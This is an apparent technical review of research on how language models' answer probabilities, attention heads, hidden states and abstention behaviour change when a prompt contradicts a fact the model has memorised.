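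Adding a wrong document to a correct one made all six models less certain. Han and colleagues measure this with the "margin", the log-probability of the model's answer minus that of the alternative, which equals the log-odds when there are two options. The margin fell by an average of 2.40 when the wrong document came second and 3.79 when it came first. A fall of 2.40 divides the odds on the answer by about 11. The probabilities changed little because most answers started near certainty. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the margin fell by 4.86 with the wrong document second, but confidence fell by only half a percentage point.

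The effect of adding a correct document to a wrong one varied with the model and the order of the documents. When the correct document came first, the margin rose by 1.15 on average. It rose in four of the six models, by as much as 3.95 in Qwen3-8B. When the correct document came second, the margin rose in only two models and fell by 0.25 on average. So conflict between documents doesn't lower confidence by itself. Han and colleagues suggest that confidence often depends on which document comes to dominate the answer.

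The margin is measured for whichever answer the model currently prefers, so it can rise while the model's confidence in its original answer falls sharply. Qwen3-8B gave the following results for the question "Can exercise lower cholesterol?"

| Documents in the prompt | Answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | YES | 16.64 |
| Correct | YES | 5.91 |
| Wrong | NO | 27.63 |
| Correct, then wrong | YES | 9.44 |
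| Wrong, then correct | NO | 14.00 |

With the wrong document, the log-odds of "YES", the right answer, fell from 16.64 to −27.63, so the model reversed its answer. The margin rose from 16.64 to 27.63, and a report of confidence alone would show only that the model had become more certain. The correct document lowered the margin, perhaps because it supports the answer only indirectly. It describes workouts that raise HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, while the wrong document says that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol".

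Reversing the order of the two documents changed 18.6% of the answers on average, and between 11.4% and 25.2% depending on the model. Every model was more accurate with the correct document first, by anywhere from 2.1 points in Qwen3.5-9B, which was not statistically significant, to 19.3 points in Phi-4. Average confidence differed by only 1.1 points between the two orders. In the cholesterol example, the answer changed even though the probability of the chosen answer rounds to 1.000 in both orders, so close calls can't explain every change. One example can't show how many of the other changed answers were this confident.

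Models did not typically split their confidence evenly between "YES" and "NO", even with both documents in the prompt. The accuracy and calibration error for the correct document alone imply an average confidence of at least 86%. Subtracting the drop from adding the wrong document leaves at least about 80%, compared with 50% for an even split. The setup can't detect probability moving to other answers. If a model would have preferred to write "It depends", the calculation divides that probability between "YES" and "NO" in proportion to their existing probabilities.

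### How close the false answer comes to a strongly held one

For some facts, a model keeps its original answer even when the prompt contradicts it. In these cases, it matters whether the false answer's probability barely rises or nearly overtakes that of the original answer. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* to make models accept new information. They used in-context editing, which means adding a new fact to the prompt, such as "Assume Tesla's CEO is Jack Ma." Because "assume" is an instruction to accept the statement, this test favours the stated answer more than a bare false sentence does.

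The paper measures the logits for the first token of the original answer and of the stated answer in Llama-2-7B-chat. It prints four examples, two in which the edit succeeded and two in which it failed. The last two columns show the original answer's logit minus the stated answer's, so a negative number means the stated answer's logit was higher.

| Original answer | Stated answer | Original logit | Stated logit | Lead before | Lead after |
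|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bulgaria | 16.6 → 12.2 | 5.6 → 18.5 | 11.1 | −6.3 |
| English | Italian | 20.2 → 19.9 | 10.5 → 20.2 | 9.8 | −0.3 |
| French | English | 19.3 → 17.6 | 12.2 → 17.1 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Europe | Australia | 27.4 → 22.7 | 13.7 → 18.1 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

The answer clearly changed from "United States" to "Bulgaria", which ended up about 540 times as probable. The two language questions ended as near ties, at odds of 1.4 to 1 for "Italian" and 1.7 to 1 for "French". The answer "Europe" didn't change, and it stayed about 100 times as probable as "Australia".

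The stated answer became much more probable relative to the model's original answer, even where it didn't overtake it. The odds of "Europe" over "Australia" fell from roughly 850,000 to 1 to about 100 to 1. That drop may barely change the probability of "Europe", because a lead of 100 to 1 is still close to certainty if no other answer has much probability. The size of the initial lead didn't decide the outcome in these examples. "French" had the smallest lead before the edit, at about 1,160 times the probability of "English", and kept it, while "United States" lost a larger one.

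Bi and colleagues observe more generally that the stated answer's logit rises sharply, while the original answer's stays much the same or falls somewhat. By the earlier arithmetic, this pattern produces a split or a move to the stated answer. But since only differences between logits affect the probabilities, comparing the gaps in the table is safer than comparing one token's logit across two prompts. Other answers may have ranked above both, since the paper reports that "United States" fell to fourth place and "Australia" reached only third, but it doesn't give those other answers' probabilities.

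They call facts that resist editing "stubborn knowledge" and attribute most failures to an extremely small remaining gap in probability between the original and stated answers. That explanation fits "French" but not "Europe". It also fits poorly with their results on a larger set of stubborn facts, where the stated answer's probability was mostly low. In a near tie like the one between "French" and "English", the stated answer would have a probability above one third unless other answers took a large share. Near ties are therefore unlikely to be the usual reason for failure, though some doubt remains because the share for other answers is missing.

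Their method for overcoming this resistance gives another way to judge the distance. It subtracts 0.2 times each token's original log-probability from its new one, which penalises answers that were already likely. On the printed logits, this would reduce the lead of "French" by about 1.4, enough to reverse it, and the lead of "Europe" by about 2.7, which is not enough. The full method also boosts words related to the edit. On facts where more than two thirds of earlier attempts had failed, it raised the share of accepted edits in Llama-2-7B-chat from 37.8% to 55.9%. For many of these facts, the stated answer was close enough to the original one for a modest adjustment to put it ahead.

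### Lower entropy after conflicting evidence

*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) measured entropy before and after giving models evidence against their own opinions. Each model rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", then generated a counter-claim to each rating. A second prompt showed the model its earlier rating and attributed the counter-claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The prompt also cited one of four levels of evidence for the counter-claim, from a pilot study of 24 people to a large randomised trial.

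For the two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers calculated the entropy over the seven ratings and divided it by its maximum, so that 0 means one rating has all the probability and 1 means all seven are equally likely. In Qwen, entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.46 on a claim that blue-light glasses hardly help with eye strain, and from 0.65 to 0.43 on a claim that ice baths after strength training hinder muscle growth. In Llama, it rose from near zero to between 0.18 and 0.34 on three claims, but fell from 0.56 to 0.33 on a claim that static stretching before intense exercise has no benefit.

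A model's rating could change even as its entropy fell. Qi and Lerman score persuasion as positive when the rating moves towards the counter-claim. Qwen's entropy fell by similar amounts on ice baths and blue-light glasses, but its persuasion score was 0.46 on ice baths and −0.04, almost no change, on the glasses. Llama became more certain on stretching, and its score of 1.49 there was the highest for any model and claim. This resembles the second half of the move from "Paris" to "London".

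The paper's main text reports no consistent "backfire", meaning a shift away from the counter-claim, but the appendix describes many of the same results as backfire. The appendix also gives a lower limit of about 0.35 for entropy in both models, which can't be right if Llama had values near zero. The second prompt showed the earlier rating, which may also have lowered entropy, because models tend to repeat words from the prompt.

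None of these claims is a simple fact like the capital of France. Even for the four clearly false ones, such as the claim that 5G networks break the hydrogen bonds in human DNA, the model rates its agreement instead of naming an answer. The ratings for those four changed little in any of the models. The three drops in entropy described above came from claims with some scientific support, and the model started out unsure each time. When a model knows a fact, the entropy of its answer is already low and has little room to drop.

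### Certain and wrong about a known fact

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it knows the right one and nobody has contradicted it. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) call this CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". A hallucination is a wrong answer that the model presents as fact. They started with trivia questions that a model answered correctly in its most probable output and in five random samples. Then they placed the questions in two new contexts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob tries his best on a difficult test, in a text with a few deliberate spelling mistakes.

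They kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the margin between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. The models were base and tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma gave similar results.

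Tuned models gave their wrong answers higher probabilities. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the tuned version, about 20% had at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for the right answer unless both answers begin with the same token. In the France example, this would be like giving "Lyon" 0.9 although the prompt mentions neither Lyon nor London. That 0.9 would count as "everything else", even though the model would be confident in a single answer.

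The high-confidence errors in the two settings overlapped more than chance would predict, so some facts seem prone to this kind of failure. The researchers measured the overlap as the number of errors that appeared in both settings divided by the number that appeared in either. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, it was 27.4%, compared with 3.6% for random selections of its errors.

CHOKE shows that a model can confidently give a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. The prompts contained no false statement about the fact, so CHOKE doesn't show how a contradiction affects confidence. Changing the setting alone can reverse an answer, so researchers need to control for that before attributing a reversal to a false sentence.

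### When each outcome occurs

When a plausible false passage is the only one provided, models usually switch to the answer it gives. The best evidence on confidence comes from the health questions, where the models were nearly as certain with the wrong document as with the correct one. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) found the same change of answer in newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used multiple-choice questions that all five models they tested reliably answered correctly without added text. When they added a passage supporting a wrong option, the models usually chose that option on every set of questions except FaithEval, whose passages contain openly absurd claims.

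A contradiction's plausibility seems to matter more than its mere presence. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models rely more on their own knowledge when the false passage is less plausible. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier experiments. When Longpre and colleagues swapped names in a passage, models kept their original answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues used fluent false passages, models followed them 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, although the experiments also used different models and questions.

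Few models expressed doubt when they changed their answer. Luo and colleagues asked for a short justification with each choice, and only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Responses that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the original answer. The psychology questions misled the models most often, and responses to them were the least likely to mention the conflict. However, Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned the conflict and still chose the false option. Mentioning the conflict therefore doesn't guarantee that the original answer is still the most probable one. The study didn't measure token probabilities.

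Near-even splits between the original answer and the contradicting one are less well documented. They appear in two of the four printed logit examples, and mixing correct and wrong documents moves average confidence only slightly toward an even split. For strongly held facts, the contradicting answer often becomes much more likely but remains less likely than the original, a shift that counts of changed answers miss.

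There is hardly any direct evidence that probability spreads to other answers. Studies that restrict the model to "YES" and "NO", seven ratings or a few lettered options exclude most of those answers. Models that answer freely sometimes give neither their original answer nor the one in the contradictory statement. In ClashEval, the test with altered documents, Llama-3 did this in about a quarter of its replies to questions it had first answered correctly. Such counts can include refusals, which may come from training on when to decline rather than from a flat probability distribution.

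Replies in this category aren't necessarily signs of confusion either. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false sentence followed by an unfinished copy of it, then sorted the completions into original, stated and neither. After "Craiova is located in the continent of India", Pythia-1.4B wrote "Romania" instead of "Europe". After a false sentence placing Harney County's capital in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B wrote "Burns" instead of its original answer, "Oregon". Both completions count as neither, but both are accurate, since Craiova is in Romania and Burns is the county seat. The models always wrote their most probable token, so the results don't show whether "Burns" had a probability of 0.9 or was only slightly more probable than many alternatives.

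## What happens inside the model when memory and prompt disagree

To find out why "Paris" loses probability, researchers measure how much each part of the network adds to the logits of "Paris" and "London". They also switch parts off or strengthen them and check which answer the model gives.

### How the two answers reach the output

Current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, the network keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads carry information between positions. They give every earlier position a weight, which determines how much of its information they carry over. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT-2 to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, so researchers often describe these layers as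 storing facts and the attention heads as delivering them.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the work of layer $l$ as

$$x^l = x^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

Here $x^l$ is the hidden state after the layer, $a^l$ is what the attention heads add, and $m^l$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the network rescales (normalises) the hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get one logit per token. Because the hidden state is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions, apart from the rescaling. Researchers can therefore multiply a single head's output by the same matrix to see how much it adds to the logits for "Paris" and "London". Doing this with the whole hidden state after an intermediate layer shows which token has the highest logit at that depth. This technique, called the logit lens, is less reliable in early layers.

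To recall the original answer, the model carries the subject to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the next word. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified two heads in GPT-2 small that carry a country's name to this position. One of them, L9H8 (layer 9, head 8), also helps look up the capital. When the researchers decoded this head's output for a country, the correct capital was among the five highest-scoring tokens.

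Attention heads copy the stated answer from the prompt. Induction heads complete repeated patterns: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the logit of B after the next A. In "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is", they raise the logit of "London". *Llama See, Llama Do* identified "entrainment heads", which copy less selectively and promote even random tokens from the prompt. Liu and Chu studied the effect of whole sentences, masking heads to search for the smallest set whose removal makes that effect disappear.

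### The arithmetic of a conflict

Suppose that at the end of the prompt "Paris" has a logit of 8, "London" has 2, and everything else, treated as a single outcome, has 4. The table shows what happens when copying adds 5 to the logit for "London", and what happens when either of two further changes follows. All the numbers are invented.

| | Logits (Paris, London, everything else) | Paris | London | Everything else |
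|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 8, 2, 4 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Copying adds 5 to London | 8, 7, 4 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Copying, then 3 subtracted from London | 8, 4, 4 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Copying, then all logits halved | 4, 3.5, 2 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Copying takes about a quarter of the probability away from "Paris" but leaves it about 55 times as probable as everything other than the copied answer. Copying alone doesn't change that ratio, however strong it is, so it can't produce the spread to other answers described earlier.

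Flattening can move probability to answers that nobody mentioned. Halving every logit is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 2. If all tokens other than "Paris" and "London" are treated as a single option, halving cuts the lead of "Paris" over that option from 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The effect is larger when the option is split into many tokens. If forty equally likely tokens share the original 0.01, halving each of their logits raises their total to 0.35, with "Paris" at 0.41 and "London" at 0.25. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so even mild flattening could move a lot of probability this way. But flattening never changes the order of the tokens, so "Paris" remains the most likely in both versions.

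Probability can also spread to other answers because the logit for "Paris" is lower, meaning weaker recall. Experiments are needed to determine whether real conflicts involve copying, flattening or weaker recall.

### Heads that favour one of the answers

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested whether single attention heads decide between the original and the stated capital. They took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4B had answered with the true capital and 100 that it had answered with the false one, and calculated how much each of the model's 384 heads added to one city's logit compared with the other's. They then picked the most effective "memory head", in layer 15, and "in-context head", in layer 19, and multiplied each head's output by different factors.

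Without any intervention, the model gave the stated city on 26% of 62,992 prompts and the true capital on 43%. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 changed these shares to 86.2% and 4%. The negative factor makes the head suppress the true capital, which is a stronger intervention than switching the head off, so the result exaggerates its normal influence. About 21 percentage points of the stated city's gain came from prompts on which the model had named neither city.

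Moving answers back toward the true capital was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of true capitals only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough if feed-forward layers store the facts.

The memory head is specialised, with weights that mainly promote geographical words. The same settings failed on CounterFact, which also covers companies, people and dates. On that dataset, the model gave both the original and the stated answers less often, and gave more invalid replies. Disrupting a head can therefore make both answers less common, although here the cause was an artificial change, not a false sentence.

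Ortu and colleagues used facts from CounterFact to write 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", choosing only facts that the model completed correctly without the added text. GPT-2 small gave the false answer a higher logit than the true one on 96% of the prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so on about 70%. These rates are probably higher than a plain false sentence would produce, because "Redefine" reads as an instruction to change the fact.

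The researchers used the logit lens to follow both answers through the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Information about the true answer first builds up at the subject, "iPhone", while the stated answer is strongest at the word "Google". At the end of the prompt, the logits for both answers start below 1 and climb to around 15. The stated answer begins to lead after the fifth layer, and attention contributes more to that lead than the feed-forward layers do. In layer 9, two attention heads provide 65% of the push towards the stated answer.

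Two heads in the last two layers provide about 70% of the total push toward the true answer. They attend mainly to "Google" and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the network, rather than carrying the true answer from "iPhone" as one would expect. Removing both heads cut the model's rate of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised it to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised its rate from 30% to 50%.

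This is the third row of the invented table, where "Paris" regains nearly all of its probability because the logit for "London" falls. The probability of "Paris" after a false sentence therefore reflects both how strongly the network recalls the fact and how well it suppresses copied words. Two models could recall the capital equally strongly and still show very different drops in that probability.

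### Heads that do both jobs

The division into memory heads and copying heads already looks doubtful in GPT-2 small. L10H0 is the second of the two heads that carry the country's name to the final position, but Ortu and colleagues list a head with the same label among those that most strongly promote the stated answer. The earlier analysis of factual recall also found L10H0 active in many tasks, including some that depend only on the prompt.

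Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested the division directly. They asked a small Gemma model for capital cities with no false text, with one false sentence, and with a coherent paragraph of false evidence. In each condition, they set one component's output to zero at a time and measured the probability of the true answer.

Removing nearly any component lowered the true answer's probability when there was no false text, but raised it after the false paragraph. After the single sentence, the results were mixed. None of the model's 26 layers raised the probability in all three conditions when removed whole, and only one feed-forward layer and six attention layers did so when removed separately.

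Removing the same head could also have opposite effects in different prompts. Of the four heads whose removal most raised the stated answer's probability after a single false sentence, two lowered it when removed after a paragraph. Removing head 3 in layer 9, for example, raised the probability by 0.13 after the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph. Li and colleagues call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. A head's effect depends on what earlier layers have added to the hidden state.

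For the same reason, the effects of removing heads don't simply add up. After a false paragraph, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. The logits in any single run are still sums of contributions, but removing an early head changes the input to every later one, so the run without it has a different set of contributions.

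A small theoretical model shows how one head can come to do both jobs. The paper describes a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and two tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and repeating the word that followed an earlier trigger. The second head can solve both, and for a simplified version the researchers prove that ordinary training produces such a head. When a prompt calls for both tasks at once, the model gives the remembered fact if

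$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the copied word otherwise. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the word available for copying and to the subject. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the remembered fact. Attention enters through an exponential, so a modest change in $C_1$ or $C_2$ can tip the result. The rule always selects one of the two answers, which fits a change of answer much better than a spread to many others.

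### Whether conflict flattens the distribution

The final normalisation lets the network flatten its output distribution. It divides the hidden state by its overall size, so if a component adds a vector that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, the hidden state grows and every other contribution shrinks. The logits then move closer together without any token being singled out. Researchers have found units in the last feed-forward layer that write mostly in such directions, and call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output while hardly affecting the ranking of the tokens.

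Tighidet and colleagues tested whether these neurons suppress copying. In Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they fixed 12 of them (about 0.15% of the neurons in the layer) at their average activity, then repeated the completion test with false sentences. Of the completions that had matched neither answer, 2.5% switched to the stated answer, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons instead. Of the completions that had matched the original answer, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

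In Phi-1.5, fixing the entropy neurons changed more completions in total than 99% of the random sets did. The evidence is weaker for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where the figures were only 91% and 92.5%. Even in Phi-1.5, more than 99% of the original answers stayed the same, so these neurons can't be what usually decides a conflict. Flattening the probability distribution can't explain the changed answers by itself either, because it doesn't change which token is most probable. The experiment counts changed answers, so it doesn't show whether entropy neurons lower the model's confidence when a prompt contradicts a fact.

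Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, did find a rise in entropy, but for a conflict within the model's memory. They trained GPT-2 XL further on invented biographies. For 1,000 people, the training text contained two versions that disagreed about a university or an employer, and for another 1,000 it contained only one. They trained a second copy of the model on the same biographies without the contradictions. The researchers used the logit lens to measure entropy after each layer.

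Entropy fell steadily through the middle layers in both copies. From layer 40 of 48, it kept falling towards 0 in the clean copy but rose towards 1 in the conflicted one. If entropy is measured in bits, an even split between two answers gives a value of 1, so the rise may reflect two competing answers rather than probability spreading across many answers. Three other models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

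The late layers also had some control over the outcome. Pham and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in the conflicted model with the output from the clean one and counted how often the answer flipped. With the best layer for each model, it flipped in 21% to 67% of the cases with invented people and 14% to 43% of those with real-world facts. The results show that late layers can undo confidence that built up earlier. But none of these prompts contained a false statement, so it has yet to be shown that a sentence such as "The capital of France is London." makes them do so.

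A paper from MIT and the AI lab of Cognizant, a technology company, gives the opposite account. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) report that a conflict can ruin recall without raising the entropy of the output. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a five-digit code for each of 1,600 invented identifiers, such as E000123, by training small add-on weights. They therefore knew exactly what the model had learned and could contradict it by putting a different code in the prompt. They trained one version on examples that all had the same wording, and another on examples in 53 different wordings, some with irrelevant text in front.

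When training used a single wording, the model recalled the codes only in response to that wording, and it gave the prompt's code in every conflict. With varied wordings, the result depended on which part of the network was trained. After training of the feed-forward layers, the model recalled every code but could no longer read one from the prompt, even when nothing contradicted it. After training of only the part of attention that determines where heads attend, the model still read the prompt correctly 95% of the time but recalled just 12% of the codes. This agrees with the usual view that feed-forward layers store facts.

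When the prompt contradicted its memory, the model with the stronger memory got the first digit of the learned code right about 77% of the time. Accuracy then fell with each digit, almost to chance by the fifth. But entropy stayed flat, meaning the model wrote wrong digits as confidently as right ones.

Liang and colleagues explain this with attractor basins, regions that the hidden state tends towards, one for each learned fact. They located each region's centre by averaging the hidden states produced by several wordings of a question. Just before the model wrote the first digit of a contested code, its hidden state was closest to the correct centre in 96% of cases, but the model got that digit right in only 77%. On their account, the false code pulls the hidden state away from the correct centre as the model writes, and the output layer can't detect this.

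Two answers can compete even if entropy stays flat. Entropy is high only when the answers are nearly tied, so it can stay low on average if one answer ends up much more probable than the other in most conflicts. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern with their health questions.

The codes are also unusual facts. They have no meaning, the model learned them in a brief extra round of training, and it has five chances to get each one wrong, whereas the name of a capital city is usually determined within a token or two. The researchers did test 196 ordinary factual questions, but they were checking whether they could detect made-up answers, and no false statement contradicted the facts. The result with the codes shows that conflict doesn't have to raise entropy, but not how often entropy stays flat when a prompt contradicts a well-known fact.

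### What the hidden state keeps

If the hidden state can be closer to the right answer than the output is, the output probability doesn't reflect everything the network has computed. Researchers can examine the hidden state with a probe, a simple classifier they train to predict something from it.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of method to look for signs of conflict between passages in the same prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, hidden states for conflicting evidence could be separated from those for non-conflicting evidence, and different types of conflict became detectable at different depths. The main trends also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

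A model can have that internal signal and still answer badly. On questions where one passage contained misinformation, the best of seven models, GPT-5, was right 61.5% of the time. In summaries of documents about different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of Llama's measured use of the evidence. A probe shows only that information about the conflict is present, and later layers may make little use of it. The experiment tested conflicts between passages, so it doesn't show whether hidden states register a conflict with the model's own memory.

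The clearest evidence that a model retains a fact after reading a contradiction is that its correct answers can be restored. Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, runs the model twice on the same prompt. The first run records the outputs of a few selected attention heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs, positive or negative, at the same heads. Across six kinds of fact, the Gemma model answered 78.1% of questions correctly with no false text in the prompt, 11.3% after a false sentence, and 0.2% after a false paragraph. JuICE raised the last two figures to 75.3% and 73.4%.

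The researchers chose the heads using four examples, all about capitals, so the adjustment couldn't have supplied the names of authors or company founders. Those names must have come from the model's weights. A model can therefore still hold most of the facts even when it gives almost no correct answers after a false paragraph.

A false statement can change a model's internal representation of a fact as well as its output. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gave models false claims, either in the prompt or through further training on synthetic documents, and then applied probes that normally separate true statements from false ones. For both methods, the probes mostly classified the new false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The main exceptions were the most egregious claims.

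A stricter test, which the paper calls adversarial probing, could still distinguish most of the implanted claims from true statements. So a false claim in the prompt comes to resemble a known fact inside the model, but not exactly. If a truth probe classifies "Paris" as false after the sentence about London, that is no better evidence of lost knowledge than a low output probability, because the prompt affects the probe's result too and leaves the weights that produced "Paris" unchanged.

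## Whether conflict pushes both answers below a confidence threshold

In one of the tests described earlier, a Llama model mostly declined to answer questions it knew once the prompt contained a wrong fact. One possible explanation is that the contradiction leaves a model with no answer it is confident enough to give. The argument runs as follows:

1. The false statement lowers the probability of the original answer.
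2. The stated answer gains probability, but not enough to become a confident answer itself.
3. The model gives an answer only when its confidence is above some threshold.
4. Neither answer reaches the threshold, so the model hedges or abstains.

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes plain refusals, expressions of uncertainty, and replies that give several views without preferring one. By this definition, a model that mentions both Paris and London but endorses neither has abstained.

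### The arithmetic

Let $p$ be the probability of "Paris", $q$ the probability of "London", and $r$ the probability of all other answers together. Since $p + q = 1 - r$, the larger of $p$ and $q$ is at least $(1-r)/2$. Both can lie below a threshold $t$ only if

$$\frac{1-r}{2} < t$$

If the threshold $t$ is above 0.5, any even split between the two answers puts both below it. If $t$ is 0.4, both can fall below it only if the other answers have a total probability above 0.2. In the invented example that total is 0.04, so one of the two cities always has a probability of at least 0.48, and a threshold of 0.4 could never make the model abstain.

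Both answers are below the threshold whenever $p$ lies between $1 - r - t$ and $t$, so the split doesn't have to be even. With $r$ at 0.04 and $t$ at 0.77, that range runs from 0.19 to 0.77. Suppose increasingly persuasive false statements move "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.01, with "London" gaining what "Paris" loses. The model should first answer "Paris", then abstain, and finally answer "London". Abstention should therefore rise and then fall as the false statements get stronger, which would not happen if the model switched directly from one answer to the other.

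That range is narrow in logits. At its edges, one city is about four times as probable as the other, so within the range the two logits differ by no more than 1.4. In the four examples that Bi and colleagues printed, the added sentence changed the gap between the two logits by 6.6 to 17.4. A shift of that size can easily move the gap past the range or leave it well short. Two of the four examples ended inside the range, if other answers had little probability.

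### Where a threshold could come from

Plain decoding, which always takes the most probable token, has no confidence threshold. It will produce "Paris" at a probability of 0.05 if every other token has a lower probability. Like any other answer, "I don't know" begins only when its first token is the most probable.

A split between two answers doesn't by itself make the model more likely to say "I don't know". Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 8, the first token of "I don't know" has 7, and "London" has 2. The probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero. If copying from the prompt raises the logit of "London" to 8, both cities end up at 0.42 and "I don't know" falls to 0.16. Both answers are now below 0.5, but the model is less likely to decline. Flattening the logits wouldn't put "I don't know" first, because it preserves the order of the tokens.

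The hypothesis requires some part of the network to raise the logit of declining when the available answers are weak, and training would have to create that link. Developers can also impose a threshold from outside the model by discarding answers whose probability is too low, but then the software abstains rather than the model.

### Experiments on confidence and abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects its behavior. They used 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In the first round, the models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability of that choice. They calibrated this probability by dividing the logits by a temperature fitted on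 another 1,000 questions to make confidence match accuracy.

In the second round, a fifth option let the models decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The researchers then modelled the chance of abstaining as

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

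$C$ is the calibrated confidence from the first round, and $D$ is a difficulty score, the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly. The fitted threshold is the confidence at which a model declines half the time. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the fitted slopes. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Questions declined | Fitted threshold | Confidence at which it declines 75% of the time | Confidence at which it declines 25% of the time |
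|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0 | 74 | 54 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 77 | 55 | 99 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8 | 67.5 | 43 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2 | 38 | 19 | 58 |

All four models declined to answer more often when their confidence was lower. In GPT-4o, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty or any other variable in the regression. But the shift around each threshold is gradual. GPT-4o still answers a quarter of the time at 55% confidence. Gemma would need confidence below 25% to decline 75% of the time, which is impossible because the most probable of four options always has at least 25%. GPT-4o's threshold also depends on the regression, falling from 77% to 56% when calculated from the published coefficients for confidence alone. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it declined only 4% of the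 questions.

These thresholds apply to calibrated confidence, which can be far lower than the raw token probability. For GPT-4o, the researchers divided the logits by 4.1. After this scaling, an option needs a raw probability of at least 0.993 to reach 77%. If two options had raw probabilities of 0.48 each and the other two had 0.02 each, the calibrated confidence in each leading option would be between 0.26 and 0.34, depending on the model's temperature. Both would be below every threshold in the table, even Gemma's. A near tie between "Paris" and "London" could therefore easily put both answers below the threshold, if temperatures fitted on ordinary questions still apply after a false statement.

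The researchers also intervened on Gemma's hidden states. They averaged these states over 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to declining, and subtracted the average over 25 questions on which the preference was slight. On 500 new questions, they then added positive multiples of this difference to the hidden states to raise the model's confidence, or negative multiples to lower it. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and about 28% with no push.

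Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to probability moving between declining and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence leads to a decision. The first figure is partly circular because it includes the probability of the option to decline, and a program that picks the most probable option declines exactly when that probability is highest. The steering direction also came from comparing answers with the option to decline. The experiment shows that something in the hidden state controls whether Gemma declines, but it is weaker evidence that this something is confidence in a particular fact.

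In a last test, models were prompted to decline if their confidence was below a given threshold, from 0% to 100%. They declined more often as the threshold rose, and more often on questions where their first-round confidence had been low. A model with a calibrated confidence of 80% should start to decline when the threshold passes 80%. But at that confidence, GPT-4o declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%, Gemma at about 54% and DeepSeek at about 76%.

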